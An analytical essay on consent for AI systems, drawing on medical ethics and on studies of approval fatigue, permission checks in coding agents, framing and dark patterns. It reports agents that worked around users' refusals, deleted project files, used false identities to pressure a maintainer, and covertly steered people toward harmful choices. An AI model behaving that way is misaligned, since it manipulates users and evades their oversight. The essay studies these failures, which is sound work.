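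What the asker must disclose also depends on what the asker knows. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) compares two trials of a drug with risks A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B, and discloses both. In the second, the researcher knows about A, B and C but discloses only A and B. The participants in both trials hear the same information, understand it equally well and agree. Yet only the consent in the first trial seems valid, because the second researcher hid a risk she knew about.

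This makes disclosure harder to verify than it looks. The transcripts of the two conversations could be identical, so an inspector would also need to know what each researcher believed. With an AI, the inspector would need to find out what the system had inferred about the act, which may be much more than it disclosed to the user.

The person asking for consent may also have to disclose their own interests. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient alleged that his physician had concealed research and economic interests in his cells when obtaining consent to the procedures that extracted them. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue for breach of the duty to disclose, but not for the taking of his cells as property. By analogy, an AI that asks for access to private files would have to explain what the files are for and how its developer profits from them.

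Medicine also has an exception called therapeutic privilege, under which doctors can defend withholding information if they reasonably believed that disclosing it would harm the patient physically or psychologically. This exception can be humane, but Spence gave a similar reason for not mentioning the risk of paralysis. If an AI could use the exception on its own judgment, it could justify withholding the facts most likely to make someone refuse.

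### Whether the person has to understand

Most research guidelines assume that participants must understand everything researchers must disclose. Bromwich and Millum argue that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, and use two cases to show why. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The physician responsible for most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance and did not mention cancer, which the researchers thought would cause needless fear. In the second case, which is fictional, Dawn has asthma and wants to join a low-commitment study that offers free medication and up to $260. She gets bored with the consent form after two minutes, goes back to watching television, and later tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward.

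Neither the hospital's patients nor Dawn understood what they should have been told. If understanding were the test, both consents would fail. Bromwich and Millum think only the patients' consent clearly fails, because the researchers took control of their decision by hiding the facts, which is a form of fraud. Dawn had a fair opportunity to understand and didn't use it. On this view, researchers must disclose a lot to avoid deceiving people, but participants can give valid consent without understanding all of it.

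Dougherty agrees that consent can be valid despite some ignorance. People can choose not to read the details, or can try to understand them, fail, and knowingly accept the risk of going ahead. But he thinks valid consent also requires a minimum of understanding, even if the asker has done nothing wrong. Suppose a refugee is trapped in a shelter damaged by mortar fire. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. She could instead wait for engineers, who could rescue him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him first. Or she could prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush his foot. The medic and the refugee share no language, so she can only gesture that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

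The medic has hidden nothing and explained as much as she could. The refugee understands the basic nature of the act, which is enough on Bromwich and Millum's approach. Dougherty still holds that the refugee's thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic should therefore do whatever is in the refugee's best interests.

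This disagreement would affect how designers write a consent test for AI. If a fair opportunity is enough, the test can focus on how the system asked. If the person must also understand the main risks and alternatives, an honest request can still fail, and the system needs some way to check whether the person understood. Dougherty adds that someone who asks for consent and learns that the explanation hasn't worked will often have to try again. A system that can predict which explanations its users won't follow might have a duty to revise them before sending them.

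### How much people understand in practice

Medical research is a favourable setting for testing whether disclosure leads to understanding, because ethics committees usually review the forms and researchers often have time to answer questions. In a 2015 meta-analysis for the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of what clinical trial participants understood. About 76% knew that they could withdraw at any time and about 67% understood the risks and side effects, but only about 55% could name at least one risk when asked.

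The results were worse for the parts of a trial that differ most from ordinary treatment. About 53% of participants understood that they might get a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. About 52% understood randomisation, which means that their treatment is decided by chance and not by a doctor's judgment of what suits them. The underlying studies used different questions and standards, so these averages are rough.

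Participants can also remember the facts on the form and still mistake procedures done for research for care tailored to them, which researchers call the "therapeutic misconception." In 2004, Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso reported that about 62% of 225 participants interviewed across 44 trials showed signs of it. In Tam and colleagues' pooled figures, by contrast, about 62% of participants showed no sign of it. The rate clearly depends a lot on how the misconception is defined, but even by the lower estimate, more than a third of participants misunderstood what they had joined.

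Much of this misunderstanding arises without anyone trying to mislead. It can still benefit the person seeking consent, since people who think a trial is treatment tailored to them have more reason to join. A researcher who cares about the participant will try to correct the mistake, but an AI scored on how often people agree has an incentive not to.

### When pressure makes a yes involuntary

A patient with gangrene may feel that she has no choice but to accept an amputation, yet her consent can still be valid. Such cases count against measuring voluntariness by how much pressure a person feels. Alan Wertheimer, who includes wrongfulness in his definition of coercion, argues that voluntariness depends on whether someone created the pressure wrongfully. The surgeon did not cause the gangrene and does not wrong the patient by telling her about it.

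Faden and Beauchamp give more weight to the person's psychology. They hold that coercion requires a credible threat of harm so severe that the person cannot resist it, and they judge this by what that particular person can resist. A weak threat to a stubborn patient can be wrong on Wertheimer's approach because of what it proposes, but on Faden and Beauchamp's it is coercive only if the patient could not have resisted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical practice is stricter than both, because doctors generally treat a threat of even slight pain as enough to void consent.

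The hardest cases involve people with bad alternatives that the person seeking consent didn't create. The encyclopedia considers a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. His lack of a decent alternative doesn't seem enough to make his consent involuntary, since a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. It also doesn't seem to matter that poverty is unjust while disease is only unlucky. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, it was permissible for doctors to perform life-saving amputations with the victims' consent, whether or not builders who ignored safety rules had contributed to the injuries.

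In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Wertheimer reject autonomous authorisation as the test of valid consent to research. They also conclude that an offer undermines voluntariness only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. An example in the encyclopedia suggests that this view of voluntariness is incomplete. If a poor man could get a drug only by joining a trial, his decision would seem more voluntary if the researchers gave him the drug either way, even though the original offer took nothing from him.

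Wertheimer's approach is practical for checking an AI because inspectors can investigate whether a system made a person's alternatives worse more easily than they can measure how trapped the person felt. They would have to examine more than the request itself, though, since a system that controls someone's circumstances could make refusal unattractive months before it asks. They would also need to catch unspoken threats. A patient whose own doctor invites him into a study may fear that refusing will affect his care, and many ethicists consider his consent doubtful even if the doctor never meant to frighten him.

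### What consent procedures can promise

Onora O'Neill thinks bioethicists have asked too much of consent procedures. A person can agree to an act under one description without realising that another description also fits it, and no form can list every description. Consent can therefore never be complete or fully specific, and O'Neill doubts that a form can deliver autonomy in any ambitious sense. She argues that consent procedures are valuable because they give people some assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. For that, people need to control how much information they receive and be able to withdraw their consent.

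The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to the view that consent procedures serve only to prevent abuse. Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation that similar patients have understood, and this patient still gets a crucial risk wrong. The doctor hasn't deceived or coerced the patient, yet it seems that the doctor should try again. If so, consent procedures must also have another purpose. Faden and Beauchamp would say that this purpose is autonomy, but they require only substantial understanding and freedom, and they think patients in many settings already reach that level.

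O'Neill's aim is easier to turn into rules for AI because it focuses on what the system must not do. It would rule out lying about a break-in to get access to a user's messages, but would be less useful against a truthful advertising campaign for heroin.

### Giving permission and taking it back

A competent, informed patient can go along with treatment without authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. To authorise an act, a person must understand that they are giving someone else the right to carry it out and taking on some responsibility for the result. In a US national survey that Faden and Beauchamp discuss, many members of the public thought informed consent meant letting the doctor do whatever the doctor considered best, and 21% had no idea what the term meant. People who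 click "allow" only because the computer won't continue otherwise may also be submitting.

Patients can authorise one narrow procedure or give someone broad discretion, which makes the scope of consent hard to determine. In one of Dougherty's examples, Taylor asks Cameron for permission to do something surprising to him, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then punches him, Cameron can reasonably complain that he never agreed to that, because his implicit understanding of a surprise limits what he consented to. An AI with permission to "sort out" someone's finances would need to recognise similar unwritten limits.

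A patient can also change her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a competent adult who now refuses it is generally impermissible, even if she repeatedly agreed to it before, unless others are in severe danger. Research participants have a right to leave a study at any point, and the encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to waive some such rights, just as nobody can validly agree to become a slave.

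A patient has to meet fewer conditions to refuse treatment than to agree to it. If he turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, his decision is not informed, but current practice still forbids doctors to operate on him by force. Dougherty likewise says that a thumbs-down from the trapped refugee could make it harder to justify moving him, although his thumbs-up did not amount to valid consent. An AI that followed medical practice here would apply its tests of competence and understanding to a yes, but would usually have to stop at a no, whether or not the person had good reasons.

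Doctors don't follow the full consent procedure for every act. A nurse need not explain the remote risks of a blood test, and a patient who holds out an arm has normally done enough to consent. The encyclopedia reports that the requirements tend to rise with the risk, the importance of the decision and how private the matter is. They also rise when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and works without supervision, which would describe many AI systems that benefit from a yes and write their own requests. When such an asker seeks consent, the evidence that each condition is met has to be judged partly by how much control the asker has over that evidence.

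| Condition | Evidence that it is met | How the party asking can fake or shape the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Proof of age; an assessment of whether the person can make this decision at this time | Ask at a moment when the person can pass the assessment but is thinking poorly; declare a likely refuser incompetent and ask someone else |
| Disclosure | The text or a recording of what the asker told the person | Omit facts that only the asker knows; place the important ones deep in a long document |
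| Understanding | The person's explanation in their own words; answers to questions about risks and alternatives | Coach the answers; write easy questions; leave alone any mistake that favours a yes |
| Voluntariness | A history of the person's options; a private conversation with someone independent | Keep threats unstated; make the alternatives worse long before asking |
| Authorisation | A signature, click or spoken yes to a clearly described act | Present the request as a formality; describe the act so vaguely that it covers much more |
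| Right to withdraw | Trials showing that a withdrawal stops the act; records of people who have withdrawn | Make withdrawing slow or costly; complete the irreversible steps first |

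## Consent through fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention, and in how often they refuse, as a system repeatedly asks for permission. A system can get defective consent this way even if every request is accurate and plainly worded. Someone working with an AI agent can get dozens or even hundreds of permission requests in a day, while a patient may sign a handful of consent forms in a year.

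### How repetition produces a yes

Consent through fatigue usually starts with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal they have met many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's attention to computer warnings over a working week. Attention fell during the week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones also became less likely to heed permission warnings.

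Some of this inattention is reasonable. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and it takes 20 seconds to read a request properly. A person who reads them all spends more than five and a half hours for each harmful request she finds. That is worth her time if the request would have deleted her company's database, but not if it would have lost a draft she could rewrite in ten minutes. After weeks of finding nothing, she also has little evidence that reading achieves anything.

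Refusing an AI agent's request can take more effort than agreeing to it, because a refusal often leads to another interruption. The agent may stop work, ask for new instructions or come back with a different request. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

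A little extra effort can be enough to keep people from refusing consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, describes a field experiment with 40 participants on cookie notices, which websites use to get consent to tracking. When the researchers removed the refusal button from the first page of the notice, so that people had to open another page to refuse, consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points. People's views on tracking had presumably not changed, so most of the additional consent fits the definition of extracted consent.

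Finally, a person can stop the questions altogether by granting a standing permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks already off. (How far a standing permission reaches is a problem of its own, which belongs with bundled consent.)

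Repeated requests can undermine consent in different ways. Someone who has stopped reading them may not understand what she approved. If she reads a request, dislikes it and gives in to get on with her work, her consent may not have been free enough. A standing permission granted out of irritation can have both defects, and it also covers acts that nobody has described to her yet.

### Accidental and deliberate fatigue

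A coding assistant that asks before every command can exhaust its user as much as a shopping app that keeps asking for her contacts until she agrees, and both end up with a log full of approvals. The company behind the app benefits from her exhaustion, but nobody gains from it in the case of the coding assistant, whose designers wanted to be cautious.

The two differ more clearly in how they react to a refusal. The cautious assistant has no reason to repeat a request the user has turned down, but the app treats her refusal as temporary and benefits if she is more tired the next time it asks. A system that understands fatigue can also time its requests, making the unwelcome one when she is busy or has already answered many others.

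People can't always tell whether an AI system has respected their refusal or worked around it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It might have found an acceptable alternative, since agents look for other ways to finish a task when a person blocks one, but the practitioner couldn't tell. People who think their refusals change nothing have less reason to keep refusing.

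Fatigue can also benefit an asker that never planned it. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate simulated users because training rewarded approval, and a system trained on recorded consent could learn to ask late in long sessions. A company that has measured this fatigue can no longer call it an accident. Dougherty holds that an asker must put people in a good enough position to decide, which seems to apply to a company that knows its fiftieth prompt gets much less attention than its first.

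Whether the fatigue is accidental or exploited matters most when choosing a remedy. If it is accidental, designers and users both gain from fewer, clearer requests. An asker that benefits from people's fatigue has a reason to resist that change, or to cut only the requests it cares least about, so someone else has to limit its requests.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested approval fatigue in a study it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

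Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, caught the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only 6 that the check let through. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. If Anthropic had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

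Fatigue within the session can't explain most of these failures, because about 83% of testers missed the command even when it came early. Some testers may have brought habits from other software. *Trained to Accept?* (2010) reports a field experiment in which Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different consent dialogs to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, which suggests that years of clicking through licences had trained them to agree.

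The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file. They might have checked commands more carefully if their own work had been at risk. Those who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster, which could explain some of the decline.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it published the results to justify a change that lets the product run longer without interruption. The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have stopped in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. These limits make the exact figures doubtful, but the testers would have had to be far more careful to close a gap of 75 points.

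### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. It takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, although it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show fatigue, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 deserve refusal. A careful user refuses exactly those three and approves the other 97%. Another user refuses 3 in every 100 at random, without reading any. She also approves 97%, but on average she catches only 3% of the harmful requests. Planting harmful commands as a test would quickly distinguish the two users, because only the second would be likely to approve them.

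Changes in the approval rate over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic, so the refusal rate appears to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have grown tired, but the agent may also have started making fewer bad requests, or a different group of people may have been using it.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which shows that people don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. But a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, and a single command gives her much less to disagree with. Some of the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for single commands therefore comes from the difference in what users are asked to approve, and the figures alone can't show how much.

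Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real work. However, a model graded the harm, the flagged sessions were not a random sample, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

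### Reviewers and developers at work

Public software projects, where volunteers and employees review code before it is added, provide better evidence of how the same people change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the tenth of reviews done with the least experience, and 42.4% in the tenth done with the most experience. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

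In January 2025 the reviewers approved changes by AI agents less often than changes by humans in the same projects, 30.7% against 37.8%. By June they approved the AI changes about 10 points more often. Greater leniency about all code would not alone explain this shift, and the AI changes hadn't become noticeably shorter.

Yu and colleagues consider whether the reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, were giving way under a growing workload, or had become habituated. They lean towards habituation because comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, and the fall was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rates rose. But better code from the agents would produce the same pattern, because reviewers would have less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the change would be rational if quality had improved. They did not measure code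 quality directly, so the study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed but not whether they became worse at reviewing.

Of the 107 developers who answered the questions about permissions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". However, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These are self-reports, and people probably understate their carelessness.

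Developers who check their AI agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Those code checks could miss some harmful actions, such as reading a password file, that leave no trace in the code.

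Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who were not (70% to 43%). The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. This makes it seem less likely that a warning or a training course would cure approval fatigue, although a survey taken at one time can't show what a course would do.

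In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Harm was confirmed in 158 of them, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws not known to have caused damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, with some cases in both groups. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

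People are more likely to write a public report when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approvals by tired users lead to damage. But they do show why more prompts can make people less safe. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to run a command outside its protective limits led some users to remove those limits entirely. They also describe prompts that even a rested user could not judge, because a short command can start a program whose effects the prompt doesn't mention.

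### Rules on asking again

European law treats repeated asking as a possible form of manipulation. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with their use of the service.

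Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which are services that spread their users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A private assistant that sorts someone's email wouldn't obviously count. The article also excludes practices that the EU's data protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. That directive bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, email and other remote media, so an AI sales agent that kept pestering a consumer could break it.

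The Commission proposed a more exact limit in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A website or app that needs consent to use personal data on or from someone's device would have to let that person refuse with a single click. After a refusal, the company could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it, and they can change the interval. In California, a business must already wait at least 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale of their data to opt back in.

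A waiting period makes a refusal last longer, though still not as long as a yes. At two requests a year, the 14 requests that made a yes more likely than not in the earlier example would take more than six years. But the limit applies separately to each company and each purpose. A person who visits 200 websites can still get 200 first requests, and a company can argue that a slightly different use of her data is a new purpose. The Commission's proposal partly addresses the number of websites asking by letting people set their preferences once, in a browser for example, and requiring websites to respect them.

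None of this fits AI agents very well. A coding agent might ask its user a hundred different questions in an afternoon, most of them about commands and files rather than personal data. Waiting periods help when a request is repeated after a refusal, but they do little for someone tired out by requests that are all new and mostly reasonable.

### Asking less

The obvious way to reduce this fatigue is to ask fewer questions, in the hope that people will read the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested several ways of doing this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

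One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, an automated review allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to them to decide, including all 7 that went too far. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and then got about 11 prompts each on average.

Fewer prompts did not lead to more careful answers. People who had to decide everything approved 40.3% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Those with automated review approved 46.1%, even though 7 in 10 of their prompts concerned excessive actions. Those who had written their own rules approved 66.8%. Most of them had chosen "ask" for nearly everything, which postponed the decision until the assistant was waiting for an answer. All three groups reported feeling in control.

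The experiment took about 11 minutes on average and involved no real money or messages, so its results may not apply well to people worn out by months of prompts. The third group saw only actions they had asked to decide on, so their approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups' rates. Still, the results suggest that attention may not return as soon as the number of questions falls.

A system could also learn from users' answers which questions to stop asking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the agent could start approving them automatically. This seems harmless for web searches, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that a system should not treat it as a stable preference. Suppose a tired user misses 95% of dangerous requests, as the testers did late in their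 sessions, and that each answer is independent. She then has about a 60% chance of approving ten dangerous requests in a row, and a system that stopped asking after ten approvals would treat her exhaustion as permission.

Anthropic went further and replaced most of the questions with the automated check. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans used the check by default, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. On 22 October the company announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

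There is a good case for this change. If people approve nearly all requests and miss most of the dangerous ones, removing the prompts takes away very little valid consent, and the check probably prevents more damage than the prompts did. When users approve a request without thinking, the company benefits more than they do, because it can point to the record of their approval.

Preventing damage is only part of the reason to ask for consent. Suppose an AI assistant is about to email a user's sister to say that the user won't be coming to the sister's wedding. The email contains nothing dangerous, but the decision belongs to the user. Anthropic's check also covers whether an action fits what the user intended, so it may catch a case like this. But it would do so by predicting the user's wishes, and correctly predicting that she would agree is different from getting her agreement.

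Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that even better models will be limited in making such predictions, because some of what a decision depends on, such as how much risk a person will accept, may appear nowhere in her instructions. They found in April 2026 that none of the 21 deployed systems they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They are equally critical of the alternative, constant approvals, which turn users into "OK-button machines". The disagreement with Anthropic is partly about what is at stake. An unstated preference seldom matters much when an agent edits a file the user can restore, but can matter a great deal when the agent writes to her family or handles her medical records.

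Automated review brings back the gaps of a ban, because it lets through any action it doesn't flag. It also takes over part of the process of asking for consent, since it determines which questions reach the user. If the same company builds both the agent and the check, and benefits from uninterrupted work, users have to trust that it has set the threshold for asking in their interest.

People may keep some control by watching an agent and interrupting it instead of approving each step. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting suits work that a person can see and undo. It doesn't replace asking before an agent sends money or reveals a secret, because the act is complete by the time the person interrupts.

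Someone who never changed her settings has in effect given a single yes to every action the check will approve. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, she authorised those actions only if she understood that she was handing over the decisions. Anthropic tells such users about the new default in a notice inside the product, the same place where they had stopped reading prompts.

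## Consent through framing and persuasion

An AI can steer a person into consenting without lying to her, even if she is rested, reads every word and can refuse without penalty. It can choose which true statements she sees and in what order, what she compares the offer with, what happens if she does nothing, and how the words make her feel.

An assistant trying to get a user to move her savings to a new account can mention the 5% interest and leave out the fee for early withdrawal. It can also say that she is "losing £200 a year" by staying where she is, instead of saying that she would gain £200 by moving. The second trick changes the reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. People react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*), so whoever sets the reference point has some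 control over the reaction.

The emotional tone of the wording may itself affect people's choices. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes an account in which people prefer the option whose words sound more pleasant, whether or not the problem mentions gains or losses. Defaults can matter even more. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, but only 42% did when they had to opt in.

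Whoever asks for consent can also steer people by splitting a decision into separate questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once, the first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better in either case, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When people saw the two combinations written out, everyone chose the better one.

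### Survival and mortality

McNeil and colleagues (1982) ran the best-known experiment on framing in medicine, reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 424 physicians and 491 graduate students to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some saw the chances of living and others saw the chances of dying. Tversky and Kahneman give the wording and results for one version of the question, which describes the outcomes for 100 people who have each treatment.

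| Frame | Surgery | Radiation therapy | Chose radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five years | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five years | 18% |
| Mortality | 10 die during or just after surgery, 32 die within one year, 66 within five years | None die during treatment, 23 die within one year, 78 within five years | 44% |

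Both frames contain the same facts. Surgery kills some people immediately but leaves more alive after five years, so a sensible person could choose either treatment. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The framing effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

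A surgeon who wanted more operations could therefore raise acceptance from 56% to 82% without saying anything false or omitting any figures. Both versions would pass a consent test that required accurate and complete statistics. McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of being alive at various times.

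Most people's choices probably didn't depend on the frame, which makes the result less alarming. If everyone who chose radiation in the survival frame would also have chosen it in the mortality frame, then 18% preferred radiation either way, 56% preferred surgery either way, and 26% would have switched. But each person saw only one frame, so nobody can tell from an answer which group that person was in. The respondents were also only imagining their illness, whereas a real patient usually has more time and can ask questions.

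Giving people both survival and mortality figures to counter framing may not lead to a middle result. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures and people who saw only survival figures were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only mortality figures. The review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes a study with a similar pattern, in which negative wording made a more toxic but more effective treatment less attractive than positive or mixed wording did.

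### Buttons and boxes

Website designers have had years to learn which layouts get people to consent. In the experiment on cookie notices by Nouwens and colleagues, hiding the refusal button raised consent, while offering more detailed choices about tracking on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 percentage points. A regulator who wants to know what people really want has to decide which design best reflects their wishes.

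Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested a larger set of such designs, known as dark patterns, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered almost 2,000 American adults a fictitious paid data protection plan. With a neutral choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. A mild version preselected a "recommended" option to accept and made people go through further screens to decline, and 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version added more screens, some of which people couldn't leave until a timer ran out, and 41.9% accepted.

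If everyone who accepted the neutral offer would also have accepted the others, then the design produced 56% of the yeses in the mild version and 73% in the aggressive version. Some of these were extracted, since a person waiting for a timer may give in just to get away. Others probably came from people who thought the recommendation was honest. The aggressive version annoyed people, while the mild one caused little backlash, so a company that wants to keep its customers would do better with the mild one.

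### What a conversation adds

Unlike a cookie notice, which is much the same for everyone, a conversational AI can adapt its request to the person and respond when she hesitates. If she refuses to share her calendar because she worries about privacy, it can respond by talking about encryption. If she then says she doesn't need the feature, it can bring up the appointment she missed last week. Each reply may be true and relevant. A good adviser would also answer her worries, but would tell her if one of them was justified.

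A widely used AI can also learn from far more attempts than any person. A salesperson who tries two pitches on 200 customers each can't reliably detect a difference in acceptance rates smaller than about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 conversations per pitch, a 2-point difference is clear. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 700 million people a week. If each of them had one conversation a week, 10,000 conversations would take about nine seconds.

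A system can manufacture consent this way without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. It could end up using influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm without intentions can manipulate, and some say that technology does so only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether an influence reveals good reasons to the person, which closely fits a system scored on how often people accept its proposals.

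An AI agent can even pose as other people in the conversation. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in a test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

### Agents with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 233 people. Each participant got three imaginary problems about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The participants rated the options, talked to an AI, and rated them again.

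One group talked to a neutral agent that tried to help them. Another talked to an agent instructed to covertly steer them towards a harmful option. A third talked to an agent with the same kind of hidden aim and a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Agent | Money: switched to harmful | Money: switched to best | Emotions: switched to harmful | Emotions: switched to best |
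|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives rates of harmful switching in financial decisions that differ from those in the table, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim. The effect size that Sabour and colleagues report, a fairly large Cohen's h of 0.68, matches the table.

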